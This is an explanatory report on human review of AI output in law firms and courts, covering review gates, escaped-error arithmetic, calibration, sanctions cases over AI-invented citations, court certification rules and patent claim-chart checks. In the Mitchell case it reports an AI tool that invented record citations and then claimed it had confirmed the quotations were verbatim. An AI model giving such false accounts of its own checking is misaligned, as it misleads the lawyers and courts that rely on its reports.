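From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change the group, but according to the TechDispatch, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, many officials approved automated debt notices to welfare recipients without proper review, under targets that rewarded the number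 of notices over their accuracy. A law firm could create the same pressure by treating review as unbillable time and complaining whenever a reviewer delays a brief.

Reviewers have to be qualified to catch the kind of error they are checking for. A clerk can look up citations, but judging the argument takes an employment lawyer. If one person has to do both jobs, she may spend her time on the easier one. A fixed time allowance per document, which patent examiners often work under, can also leave too little time for the harder one.

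The TechDispatch recommends training reviewers on examples of the system's failures, as well as on how it works and how to operate it. It also advises employers not to scapegoat the reviewer when the system fails. These recommendations are sensible, but most of the TechDispatch's examples come from welfare, medicine, policing and transport, and it doesn't test the measures in legal work.

### The choices, the block and the log

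A reviewer needs to be able to accept an output, edit it, reject it or escalate it to someone more senior or specialised. If the attorney could only accept or reject, she would have to either discard a good lamp report because of one bad row or let the row through. She might escalate if she suspects that Japanese applications are relevant but can't read them. Escalation works only if a colleague has time to take over. The choices should also take similar effort. If rejecting requires a written explanation and accepting takes one click, a tired reviewer has a reason to accept.

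The block keeps the document inside the firm by disabling the "send" or "file" command until the reviewer signs off. Her approval covers only the exact version she signed. Otherwise she could approve version three, ask the tool to tighten the prose, and file a version four that cites a new case. People can still get around a block by emailing a downloaded copy or borrowing a partner's login. Even when the block works, it doesn't verify that she read the document before she clicked.

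The log stores a correction record for each item, containing the AI output, the reviewer's decision, any change and the reason for it. Williams would add the prompt, the tool's version and the input documents, because a court considering sanctions may need to reconstruct what happened. New York's state courts already keep the prompts of judges and court staff as auditable records. A firm can also use correction records to improve the model, if reviewers give more informative reasons than "wrong".

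A log full of approvals is easy to misread because, as Williams notes of legal tools, a high acceptance rate can reflect a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. From that figure alone, we can't tell whether the officers were careless or the ratings were good. To judge its own reviewers, a firm has to measure the share of errors they catch, for instance by planting known errors.

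### How many errors escape

Suppose a tool produces *N* outputs, each with a probability *p* of being wrong. (This is the *e* of the earlier calculation, except that it can now differ from one output to the next.) With a catch rate of *d*, the expected number of escaped errors is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *d*)

If a set of briefs has 200 citations and 5% are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors will miss 2 of the 10 wrong citations. An error rate of 5% is realistic for at least some recent models. Liu and colleagues found that 6.57% of the citations GPT-5.1 produced were invented or carried the wrong case name, not counting real cases that the model misdescribed. At that rate, the briefs would contain about 13 errors, and the reviewer would miss 2 or 3.

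Raising reviewers' catch rate from 80% to 90% halves the number of errors that get through, just as halving the tool's error rate would. A firm that can't improve the model can therefore get the same benefit by improving review.

A second reviewer can help even more. If she also catches 80% of errors, independently of the first reviewer, only 0.4 of the remaining 2 escape. But if she sees her colleague's approval and defers to it, nearly 2 still escape, even though the firm has paid for two reviews.

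The TechDispatch calls a second check the "four-eyes principle" and describes two ways to arrange it. The reviewers can work in sequence, with the second confirming or challenging the first one's decision, which suits work where there is time to deliberate. They can also work in parallel, each deciding without seeing the other's answer, so that neither can defer to the other, but someone then has to resolve their disagreements.

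Two reviewers who work separately may not be statistically independent, because they can miss the same errors. Suppose that 8 of 10 wrong citations are easy to spot and 2 are so subtle that neither reviewer would notice them. Working alone, each reviewer catches 80% of the errors, but 2 still escape both reviews. The benefit of a second review depends on how many of the first reviewer's missed errors it catches, which is a reason to give the second reviewer a different task. If one attorney has read the eight patents in the lamp report, a colleague will probably add more by running a new search than by reading the same eight again.

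### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing an output prevents an expected loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, where *L* is the loss if the error escapes. If the review costs *c*, it is worth doing when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Dividing both sides by *d* × *L* gives the routing threshold, the risk of error above which a person should review an output. With a review cost of $200, a loss of $50,000 and a catch rate of 80%, the threshold is 200 ÷ (0.8 × 50,000), or 0.5%. Few legal AI tools are likely to be wrong that rarely, so a person should review nearly every output. For an internal research note where an error would cost only $1,000, the threshold would be 25%, and the firm could skip review for many notes.

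The threshold for the expensive error doesn't depend much on how many errors the reviewer catches. It rises to only 1% if the reviewer catches just 40% of them. It would rise further if the reviewer also made some good outputs worse.

Under this rule, an expensive review can be worth doing when a cheaper one isn't, if the cheaper one is unlikely to catch the error. Suppose there is a 5% risk that the lamp report omits a document, and the omission would cost $50,000. Reading the report costs $200 and has a 5% chance of revealing the omission, so it prevents an expected loss of $125. A fresh search costs $1,000 and has a 60% chance of finding the missing document, so it prevents an expected loss of $1,500.

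All of these numbers are invented, and real ones are scarce. Williams argues that appropriate reliance on a tool requires evidence of how often it fails (*p*), how bad the failures are (*L*), and how detectable they are (*d*). Existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail at particular times, but they do not grade the severity of the failures or measure how detectable they are. A firm can still use the rule with rough guesses if the answer stays the same across the plausible range of each number. If varying a number within its range changes the answer, the firm needs to measure that number.

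### Calibration

To route outputs one at a time, software needs an estimate of *p* for each, and the obvious source is the model's own confidence. That works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 2% of the answers to which it assigns a 2% risk of error should be wrong.

Suppose a model assigns a risk of 0.1% to each of 1,000 outputs. With a review threshold of 0.5%, the firm reviews none of them and expects one error. If 5% are actually wrong, the firm misses 50 errors, which cost $2.5 million at $50,000 each. Reviewing all 1,000 outputs would have cost $200,000 and caught about 40 of the errors. If the model overstates the risk instead, the harm is smaller because the firm only pays for unnecessary reviews.

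Overconfidence is also hard to detect because reviewers see only the outputs to which the model assigned low confidence. A firm can check for it by sending reviewers a random sample of the high-confidence outputs too. For a threshold of 0.5%, it would need about 600 sampled outputs in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below the threshold, and it would have to start again after a major update to the model. An average can also mask poor calibration on one type of document, such as scanned leases.

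One lawyer Han and colleagues interviewed wanted the tool to label facts with ratings such as "credibility 99%" so she could decide where to look first. Without calibration, such a label would direct her attention away from the tool's most confident mistakes. Researchers have also trained models to decide when to defer to a person, but those decisions need testing too.

### A system for checking facts in company sales

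When one company buys another, the buyer's lawyers read the target's contracts, filings and other records, which are collected in a "data room", and report the legal risks. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXI, a system that the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and the law firm GÖRG built for this work. Lawyers review LEXI's work at two points before the final report.

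First, a model assigns each document to one or more of 72 types, such as a lease or a shareholder agreement. If several types are plausible, a lawyer sees a ranked list and can accept, edit or reject the suggestions. The type determines which questions the model then answers about the document, for instance which country's law governs a contract.

For each answer, the model must give a quotation and a page number, and label the answer as copied, inferred or not found. Software then searches the document for the quotation and highlights any match on the source page for the lawyer. A missing highlight warns her that the evidence may be invented.

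At the second review point, the reviewer checks the answer against the passage, corrects it if necessary, adds comments and a risk rating, and marks it complete. Only reviewed answers can be used as facts in the report. The model that drafts the report is instructed not to change the reviewer's risk ratings, and lawyers edit the draft before it goes to the client.

The team tested the sorting step on data rooms from two real German deals, with 76 and 73 documents. GPT-5.4, with extended "thinking" on, ranked the correct type first for 98.1% of documents in one and 95.2% in the other. For the second step, an expert compared 41 answers with reference answers, and all 41 matched. That is encouraging, but the true error rate could still be about 7%. The expert did not compare the supporting quotations, and the team has not formally evaluated the report stage. The team also did not measure how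 many errors the lawyers catch, so the results provide evidence about *p* but not *d*.

The sorting step also illustrates the calibration problem, because a document with a single clear label can skip the lawyer. With thinking switched off, GPT-5.4 suggested an average of 1.06 types per document in the second data room, so at most about 4 of the 73 documents had more than one suggestion to prompt a closer look. About 7 had the wrong type ranked first, so at least two or three would have had a single, wrong label and would then get the wrong list of questions.

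In *Does It Tie Out?*, Colombo, Boudiaf and colleagues (2025) report larger gains on a narrower task. Their company, Equall, sells software that checks whether a start-up's table of share owners agrees with its legal documents. The software extracts facts from every document, links each to its source, and arranges them into a history of share issues, transfers and amendments. It then calculates what each person should own, and lawyers investigate any mismatch with the table.

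The software averaged 85% across four data rooms on F1, a measure that combines the share of real problems found with the share of flagged problems that were real. An AI agent that searched the documents afresh for each question scored 29%. The agent did especially badly with missing documents, because a failed search looks much the same as a document that doesn't exist. Equall also reports that assisted review took about 80% less time, with the largest data room taking 5 hours instead of nearly 27. That comparison is weaker because the manual times came from customers and partners, while Equall measured the assisted times itself.

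### Every item, by threshold or at set stages

A firm can review every output, only outputs above a risk threshold, or the work at set stages. The first two are easy to compare with numbers. Suppose a tool answers 1,000 questions about contracts and gets 50 wrong.

| Arrangement | Outputs reviewed | Wrong outputs among them | Catch rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item, alert reviewer | 1,000 | 50 | 80% | 10 |
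| Every item, tired reviewer | 1,000 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Threshold, good risk scores | 200 | 40 | 80% | 18 |
| Threshold, useless risk scores | 200 | 10 | 80% | 42 |

Reviewing everything lets the fewest errors through if the reviewer stays alert, which is difficult when errors are rare. The TechDispatch notes that people who monitor a mostly reliable system become less vigilant, and suggests "awareness checkpoints", such as unannounced simulated errors. If the reviewer's catch rate falls to 50%, she misses more errors than a fresh colleague who sees only the riskiest fifth. But the threshold depends on the quality of the risk scores, and with useless scores it leaves 42 of the 50 errors in place.

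Reviewing only a random sample costs even less. The TechDispatch accepts this for very large volumes but points out that reviewers often find the error after the decision has taken effect, and that people outside the sample get no protection. A firm can use a sample to check how well its gate works, but the unsampled outputs have not passed through a gate.

Review at set stages is useful when later steps build on earlier ones. If a model classifies 100 documents by type and then answers 10 questions about each, a lawyer who checks the types first can prevent one wrong type from spoiling 10 answers. She can't catch later mistakes at that stage, so the work needs another check before release. By then she may be reviewing a long, polished report on the afternoon it is due, and her earlier approvals may make her less inclined to question it.

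The arrangements can work together. The signer of a court filing has to check every citation anyway, and she can use automatic checks to decide where to start. When a firm sorts thousands of contracts internally, a threshold with a random sample of the "safe" outputs is easier to justify, because a lawyer can still correct a misfiled lease before anyone relies on it. A patent search is better reviewed in stages. The attorney can approve the list of features and search terms before the tool runs, when adding "glare suppression" takes a few seconds, then review the finished report before it goes to the client.

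## Checking AI-drafted court filings

Checking citations is more mechanical than checking almost anything else in a brief, yet lawyers with a procedure for catching false ones have still submitted them to judges. In several of these cases, someone had run a check, but on an earlier draft or with a tool that couldn't catch false citations.

### One authority at a time

The employee's lawyer has a draft that cites five decisions. For each one, she or a colleague should go through five steps:

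1. Find the decision in a primary source, such as the court's website or a database of full opinions, and compare its name, court, date and page number with the brief. A summary from an AI tool is no substitute, because the tool may have invented that too.
2. Compare every quotation with the opinion, word for word. It also matters whose words they are, since an opinion may set out the losing side's argument or include a dissent.
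3. Read enough to confirm that the decision supports the sentence that cites it. This usually means the facts, the cited passage and the outcome.
4. Confirm that the decision is still good law. A citator, which lists later decisions that mention a case, will usually show whether a higher court has reversed or overruled it.
5. Record who did each step, when, and on which version of the brief.

The first step catches an invented case within a minute or two. The third step takes the longest. Assuming ten minutes per decision, a brief that cites 30 decisions needs five hours of reading, often on the day before it is due. None of the steps will find a source that the draft should have cited but didn't.

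### Real cases, invented law

The third step would have caught the errors in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026), a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. On 22 January 2026 the plaintiffs filed a brief that their lawyer had revised with a generative AI tool. Five days later, the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs filed a corrected version the next day. They removed the quotation marks from the false statements of law but left the statements in.

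For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries almost always have financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve. *Perconti* is a real decision from 2002, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. Vice Chancellor Lori Will, the judge reviewing the brief, found no such principle in the decision.

A reviewer who only looks up citations would pass that sentence. The correction made the error harder to find, because a text search can show that a quotation is missing from an opinion but not that a paraphrase is wrong. The plaintiffs' lawyer assured the court that the cited authorities "are real", but this didn't address the objection that he had misdescribed them.

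Will ordered him to explain how the brief came about, including who had entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received, which databases they had used, and whether he had read the opinions before filing the correction. Those questions are a good guide to what a firm should record at the fifth step.

### Who has to read the cases

In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a California appeal decided in July 2026, a lawyer and his paralegal each thought the other had checked the new quotations in a brief. According to extracts from the opinion in the US magazine Reason, the lawyer, Floyd, used generative AI to add material to the brief during recesses in another trial. His paralegal had verified the sources in the previous draft. He asked her to verify the new quotations too, but after "a brief exchange" she believed he already had. The brief went to the court with fictitious quotations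 on important points.

This checkpoint had no mechanism to block filing. If the firm had been unable to file the brief until every authority had a reviewer's name beside it, the missing names would have shown that no one had checked the new quotations. The paralegal's approval of the earlier draft would also have lapsed when Floyd added to it.

Floyd said that his office followed the California State Bar's guidance, which requires a lawyer to review AI output before it goes to a court. But he had intended to leave that review to the paralegal, and the court held that this plan was inadequate even without the misunderstanding. The judges ordered him to pay $1,500 and noted that he had waited more than three months to withdraw the misstatements after learning of the problem.

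They also thought he should have been suspicious. The AI had supplied quotations that stated exactly the proposition he wanted, including one supposedly from the California Supreme Court, yet he had found none of them when he researched the same issue for the trial court. Reviewers short of time could start with authorities that fit the argument suspiciously well.

The opinion still leaves room for delegation. The judges criticised Floyd for not planning to have "any other lawyer" review the cases, and wrote of his duty to personally review the principal authority his argument relied on. On that reading, a paralegal could look up citations, compare quotations and run the citator, a second lawyer could read the minor cases, and the signer would read the decisions that the argument depends on. This division seems sensible because it gives the most senior reader the question that needs the most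 judgement.

In *Leiske*, the lawyer who signed the brief was penalized even though a junior lawyer had helped check it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the judge's final opinion of 13 November. The signer, Richard Rollo, had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. He had to pay $2,500 of his own money, although his clients had won the underlying dispute. Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool he used, which the firm had not approved for general use.

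Will excused the firm from joint responsibility. Its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training before Rollo filed the brief. The ruling gives other firms a reason to adopt such measures, but it may also encourage them to stop there, even though the measures did not prevent the filing. A more demanding test would be whether the firm's filing system could have stopped a brief that nobody had properly checked.

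### Several signatures and no check

Lawyers from outside a US court's district often work with local counsel, a lawyer admitted to practise there who also signs the papers. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a magistrate judge in a Delaware federal case found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. Local counsel took responsibility for the filing's errors but avoided a sanction after explaining that he had received it at the last minute.

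Local counsel's signature would have looked like a second check to anyone reading the brief, but he had little time to make one. Sparing him was understandable, since refusing to file might have made the client miss its deadline. But if courts regularly spare local counsel, these lawyers will have less reason to insist on time to read. It would be better for the lawyers to agree at the start of a case that local counsel will receive each draft two days before the deadline, along with the record of who checked the citations.

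In *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, a patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five of one side's lawyers had broken Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authorities. Although five lawyers had signed, nobody had checked the citations before filing. The court released one of the five from further sanctions.

### An AI as the second reviewer

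Brian Mitchell, the patent attorney reprimanded by the USPTO in 2026, arranged a second review but assigned it to another AI. His errors concerned claim construction, the stage of a patent case when the judge decides what disputed words in the claims mean. In a case about the bicycle lamp, the parties might disagree on whether "sensor" includes a camera. Each side supports its proposed meaning with passages from the intrinsic record, which consists of the patent's text and the file of correspondence between the applicant and the patent office.

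Mitchell represented Magpul, a maker of firearm accessories, and proposed meanings for 10 terms in two patents on ammunition magazines. Only two of his 48 supporting citations to the record were real, according to Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI*. He told the judge that he had uploaded the record and asked an AI tool to pull citations from it. He then asked the tool to confirm that the quotations were verbatim and to double-check its work, and it replied that it had done both. He submitted the results to a second AI, which in his words "compounded the problem".

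Mitchell had the documents, so an ordinary text search could have tested each quotation in seconds. Only two of the 48 citations were real, so opening any three would have revealed at least one false one. A second AI that caught 90% of the false citations would still have left four or five in the chart.

In Magpul and Mission First Tactical's *Joint Status Report* (2025), Mitchell maintained that his proposed meanings were grounded in the record and that only the supporting citations were wrong. He admitted that he had not checked the citations thoroughly against the source documents and had taken on more work than he could manage alone. As a sole practitioner, he had no colleague to review the filing before he submitted it, so he would have had to pay an outside reviewer or ask the court for more time.

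According to IP Update's *Hallucinated help*, the patent office reprimanded a lawyer who had never appeared before it, even though the district court had declined to sanction him. The office's notice warned practitioners that AI errors "are not limited to extrinsic sources such as statutes, regulations, and case law". A check of a filing therefore has to cover references to exhibits, witness statements and patent files as well as cases. Automatic checkers that look up published decisions won't find errors in the first three.

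### An error outside the citations

A citation check would not have found the main error in a reply brief that Judge Jennifer Choe-Groves considered in August 2026 in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc.* A patent owner's lawyer had used an AI system to outline the brief, find helpful statements in a deposition and write a first draft. While editing, he "jumped from section to section" and missed a one-page section that proposed a different meaning for the claims from the one his client had argued for throughout the case.

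He told Judge Choe-Groves that his sources were authentic and that he therefore had not broken Rule 11. The judge declined to sanction him but warned that further AI mistakes in the case might lead to sanctions. The other side had already spent time answering arguments that both sides then had to strike from the joint brief.

Someone should read the document from start to finish after the individual checks, with the client's earlier filings at hand. Software could mark each paragraph that nobody has opened since the AI wrote it. This would show lawyers which paragraphs they had missed, but not whether they had read the others carefully.

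### Correcting a brief after filing

One false citation suggests that the rest of the brief, and often the same lawyer's other papers, may contain more errors. Mitchell's opponent identified problems with two claim terms, and Mitchell then found in his own review that the problems extended much further. In *Leiske*, the defendants found similar errors in another set of the plaintiffs' briefs. A lawyer who learns of one error should repeat the full check on every authority, including those nobody has questioned, before filing a correction.

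How quickly and honestly a lawyer discloses an error also affects how judges respond. Choe-Groves gave weight to the lawyer's quick disclosure and candour. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who instead blamed fabricated quotations on a draft filed by mistake and did not disclose that they came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's internal investigators found that he had intentionally breached his duty of candour. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has warned that there is "no upside" to denying AI use or presenting a hallucination as a typing error, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

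The need to correct a brief quickly can conflict with the need to correct it carefully. The *Leiske* plaintiffs filed their correction within a day, but it didn't fix the brief. A lawyer can avoid the problem by telling the court at once that the brief is unreliable, then filing a corrected version only after someone has read the cases.

### The Tenth Circuit's certificate

Some courts now require a separate statement that a person has checked the filing. The Tenth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Colorado and five other states, posted such a rule on 20 November 2026. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. From the start of 2027, the court can respond to a breach by treating the affected issue as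 waived, striking the document, or affirming or dismissing the appeal. It can also impose fines or make the offender pay some of the opponent's legal fees.

The September proposal would have required anyone filing a document prepared with AI to confirm that a person had verified the existence of the cases, the quotations, the references and the legal analysis, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Reuters. The court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, acknowledged that lawyers already had to check their filings, but explained that the court kept seeing AI-generated material from people who hadn't checked it.

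Other courts have chosen different wording:

- One federal judge in Colorado requires a certificate on every filing, whether or not anyone used AI, and everyone who helped to draft it must sign. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, "the filer or another human" must have reviewed any AI-drafted language for accuracy.
- A magistrate judge in Pennsylvania requires parties to certify that they have checked any portion of a document generated by AI, including its citations. Yeary (2026) lists this order with similar ones from New York and California.
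- Connecticut's state courts require independent verification of AI-produced evidence as well as legal authorities, and threaten sanctions that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

A paralegal is "another human", so Floyd's plan might have satisfied the Colorado order although it failed California's standard. A lawyer can easily avoid a duty that applies only to AI-assisted documents by not mentioning the AI, but under the Colorado order she would have to lie to hide its use.

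### Do certificates help?

The main argument against certificates is that they duplicate an existing duty. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* points out that a disciplinary judge needed no special AI rule to suspend a Colorado lawyer in 2023 for filing fictitious citations from ChatGPT. It argues that a judge who suspects a lawyer isn't checking AI output should enforce Rule 11 against that lawyer instead of imposing paperwork on everyone. The article also raises concerns about privilege and work product, which protect lawyers' confidential communications and preparation. The Fifth Circuit abandoned a similar rule in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were sufficient.

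The best argument for certificates is that they bring up the accuracy of citations before filing, while Rule 11 usually comes up after a false citation has caused trouble. This could help people who don't know that they have a problem. In a Tenth Circuit appeal that The Denver Gazette (2026) describes, a lawyer named Amarsingh cited seven nonexistent cases from ChatGPT. She explained that the citations had seemed accurate to her because AI tools were sophisticated and many lawyers used them. Having to state on a form whether she had looked up every case might have stopped her. Such a form might help even more with people who represent themselves and have never heard of Rule 11.

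A general certificate would probably be less useful to an experienced lawyer. Rollo had taken AI ethics courses and led training in his firm, and his signature already certified that he had made a reasonable inquiry. He could have signed a second general statement just as easily. A more useful certificate would name the person who read each authority, because a lawyer is less likely to write "read by me on 4 March" beside a case she has never opened. This would add a page or two to every filing and create more work for lawyers who were already careful.

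The Tenth Circuit's penalties may also be unfair to clients. If the court dismisses an appeal because of false citations, the client loses the case for her lawyer's mistake. Fines on the lawyer seem a better first response, with dismissal for repeated or deliberate breaches. The court could test whether its rule works by comparing the rates of false citations in samples of filings from before and after January 2027.

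### Charlotin's count and the decline in 2026

Charlotin's database is the most widely cited count of these failures. It listed just over 1,600, more than 1,100 of them in US courts, when Steptoe described the number as "still climbing", and the total had reached 2,184 by October 2026. However, Henderson reports that Charlotin has found a decrease in 2026, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models.

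Both statements can be true, because a running total keeps growing even when fewer cases arrive each month. The decline is good news, but it is hard to tell how much of it reflects better checking. Because judgments lag behind filings, the cases decided this year partly reflect how lawyers worked last year. The final opinion on the January 2026 *Leiske* brief, for example, came out in November. The count could also fall faster than the number of misleading briefs if newer models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, an error that is harder for courts to spot.

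The count also doesn't account for how many filings were prepared with AI. Brinsa cites Stanford researchers who estimated that the share of lawyer-filed complaints in Santa Clara County, California, that showed AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. If AI use grew that much everywhere while the number of hallucination cases stayed level, the rate per AI-assisted filing would have fallen by about 85%. This figure is rough because it extends one county's data to the whole world, and because complaints, which open a lawsuit, usually cite far fewer cases than briefs do.

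### How often the research tools are wrong

For a single firm, the error rate of its own research tool matters more than the worldwide count. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and measured hallucination rates of 17 to 33%, though these figures are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if its source did not support it, so the rates include errors like those in *Leiske*.

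In October 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI reported a test that compared ChatGPT and three specialist products, none of them from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, with a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. The AI products scored between 74 and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The scores combine the accuracy of an answer with the quality of its sources, so they don't convert directly into error rates. They suggest, however, that a lawyer who redoes the research from scratch may introduce new mistakes. Checking a particular claim against a particular court opinion is more reliable.

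Error rates per answer and per citation are also easy to confuse. The 6.57% error rate for GPT-5.1's citations in the test by Liu and colleagues can't be compared directly with the 17 to 33% error rate for answers, because one document can contain many citations. If citation errors occur independently at the 6.57% rate, a document with five citations has a 29% chance of containing at least one error, and a brief with 30 has an 87% chance. Even if a tool got only one citation in 200 wrong, about one in seven 30-citation briefs would contain an error.

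## Review points in patent searching and drafting

For the bicycle lamp, a patent attorney searches for earlier inventions, drafts the claims and description, answers the patent office's objections, and advises the company whether it can sell the lamp without infringing other people's patents. AI tools can produce a first version of all four, but she has to check each one for different mistakes. She also has to make one check before she types anything into a tool.

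### Before the invention goes into a tool

In Europe, an inventor who makes her invention public before applying for a patent usually loses the right to one. US law gives her a year to apply after her own disclosure. Gray (2026), in *Risks (and safeguards) in the use of AI by IP professionals*, warns that free AI services train on what users enter, and that non-confidential disclosure destroys novelty. One could argue that a prompt on a company's server isn't public because the public can't read it, but a client would not want her patent to depend on that argument.

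The institute of European patent attorneys, epi, adopted guidelines on generative AI in November 2024. Under the guidelines, as reproduced in *Navigating Ethical Challenges in AI* (Checcacci, 2025), attorneys should not use a model if they doubt that it will keep information confidential enough. They must set up separate accounts if a model might carry one client's prompts into another client's work. US attorneys have similar duties. AIPPI's *AI Governance in Patent Attorney Practice* notes that export control and foreign filing licence rules still apply to AI tools, so a US attorney may also need to know which country the server is in.

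European attorneys must also establish in advance whether the client wants them to use generative AI. One attorney asked whether a firm's standard terms could simply say that staff may use AI unless the client objects. In epi's *Opinion from PCC on Interpretation of the Guidelines on AI*, the institute's conduct committee answered that the terms must identify the areas of work. Otherwise a client might agree to a search tool and never learn that the vendor had added a module for drafting claims. The opinion is not binding, but a firm can easily follow it by listing the approved tasks in each client's file and blocking the rest.

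### The search that missed the headlamp

The AI report on the lamp omitted the Japanese motorcycle headlamp from 2009. A wrong entry in the report's table would have been easier to catch, because the attorney could have checked it against the cited passage in a few minutes. Omissions are harder to catch because no amount of searching can prove that every relevant document has been found.

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, about three-quarters of the examiner-cited documents that the best agent failed to use had never appeared in its search results. Most of the others appeared as a title and abstract, but the agent didn't open them. The easiest check for an attorney is therefore to ask for the results that the tool found but didn't open, and skim the abstracts. That could recover up to a fifth of the missed documents, but most of the rest require a new search.

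A model's agreement with patent examiners' decisions does not show that it searched well. The model that agreed with examiners most often relied on only 19.5% of the documents they had cited.

The second search should use a different method, because a search with similar words will probably miss the same documents. Wang and colleagues gave their agents Boolean search (which returns documents containing chosen words), ranked keyword search, and semantic search (which compares meanings). A small agent they had trained found 38.7% of the examiners' documents with all three, 37.2% with semantic search alone, and 25.1% with Boolean search alone.

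A second search can work well without an agent. PatEmbed-Large, a semantic search model built for patents, placed 46.0% of the cited patents in its first 100 results, compared with 45.7% for the best agent. A second search adds more when its results overlap less with those of the first.

If the first search for the lamp used "bicycle" and "dim", the attorney could describe what the lamp does in a sentence that avoids those words and run a semantic search with it. She could also browse the patents that examiners have classified under dimming vehicle headlamps, whatever the applicants called them. Either search has a reasonable chance of finding a document about "glare suppression control" if the collection includes translated Japanese applications.

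An attorney can also test the tool on documents she already knows. Kashani (2026) did this in *QuantumNovelty* with an AI system for reviewing papers and patents on quantum computing, using three topics that each had an unmistakable founding paper. The system's literature search found only one of the three papers. Three topics are a tiny sample, but an attorney whose tool failed such a test should not tell a client that no closer prior art exists.

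### A claim chart with one false match

Suppose the second search finds the headlamp. It has all three features of the original claim, so the attorney adds two more, a clamp and a pitch sensor. The claim now has five features and covers a lamp for a two-wheeled vehicle. She asks an AI tool for a claim chart, a table that matches each feature to a passage in the headlamp application. The chart and its quotations are invented.

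| Claim feature | Passage in the headlamp application | Tool's finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A light source that projects a beam | "LED unit 2 emits a forward beam" (paragraph 7) | Match |
| 2. A sensor that detects an oncoming rider | "Photodetector 5 registers an approaching motorcycle" (paragraph 15) | Match |
| 3. A controller that lowers the beam when the sensor detects one | "Control unit 6 then tilts the beam down" (paragraph 16) | Match |
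| 4. A clamp that holds the lamp on the handlebar | "Clamp 9 grips the handlebar" (paragraph 9) | Match |
| 5. A pitch sensor that measures how steeply the vehicle points uphill, so that the controller lowers the beam further on a climb | "The beam drops further when pitch sensor 14 gives a high reading" (paragraph 31) | Match |

The tool's conclusion is that the claim is not novel.

The attorney finds the quotation word for word in paragraph 31, but that paragraph doesn't explain what pitch sensor 14 is. She looks for the number 14 elsewhere and learns from paragraph 22 that it is a microphone. Nothing in the headlamp measures a slope. The microphone measures the pitch of an approaching engine so that the headlamp can dip further for a scooter than for a lorry, because a scooter's rider sits lower than a lorry driver.

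This row would have passed a quotation check, and a reviewer who read only the highlighted paragraph would have accepted it. Because the row paired a specific claim feature with a specific sensor, she could ask whether the two measure the same thing. If the row had contained only the words "not novel", she would have had no reason to look at paragraph 22. The company might have dropped the claim, or narrowed it so far that competitors could easily avoid it.

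**Novelty.** The headlamp application lacks one feature, so the claim is novel over it. The other four matches are sound, but she should also confirm that the passages describe the same lamp, because a clamp on one lamp and a sensor on another don't necessarily disclose the combination. Gray suggests asking the AI where the document describes an example with features A and B combined. That's a good question, but she should check the answer in the document. Brian Mitchell, the attorney whose claim-construction citations were invented, also asked an AI to confirm its own work.

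**Inventive step.** The corrected chart shows that only the slope measurement separates the claim from the headlamp. The attorney can then ask whether a lighting engineer who knew the headlamp would have thought of adding it. If a car patent from 2003 describes a tilt sensor that keeps headlamps level on hills, the claim may still lack an inventive step. The attorney would have missed this question with the false match in place, because the chart would have shown no difference between the claim and the headlamp. Whoever corrects a row therefore has to redo the inventive-step analysis and usually search again for the distinguishing feature, in this case tilt sensors in vehicle lights.

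It is also safer to state in the claim what the sensor measures. If feature 5 had been just "a pitch sensor", an examiner could fairly have replied that the microphone is one. Since April 2026, the European Patent Office's guidelines have required examiners to consult the description and drawings whenever they interpret a claim. But Mathys & Squire's *European Patent Office previews the 2026 Guidelines for Examination* (2026) explains that the description cannot add a restriction that the claim's wording doesn't suggest.

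### What tests of feature-level review found

Knappich and colleagues tested AI models on this kind of chart. Their dataset, FiNE-Patents, contains 3,658 claims from European applications in computing, speech, digital transmission and video. Half are original claims that an examiner rejected as not novel, and half are the amended versions that the office later granted. For each claim, the model received the earlier document that the examiner had considered closest. It had to find the passages that disclose each feature, identify the new features and decide whether the claim was novel. The correct passages came from the examiners' written opinions, and the team used text that applicants added before grant as a stand-in for the new features.

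The best language model verdicts were 70.7% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. A small classifier scored 75.2% without seeing the earlier document, so a firm choosing by accuracy alone would have bought a tool that does not use prior art. A simpler model that the team could inspect relied partly on words such as "wherein" and "characterized", which applicants add when they narrow a claim. The classifier had probably learned similar shortcuts, but the language models didn't seem to use them.

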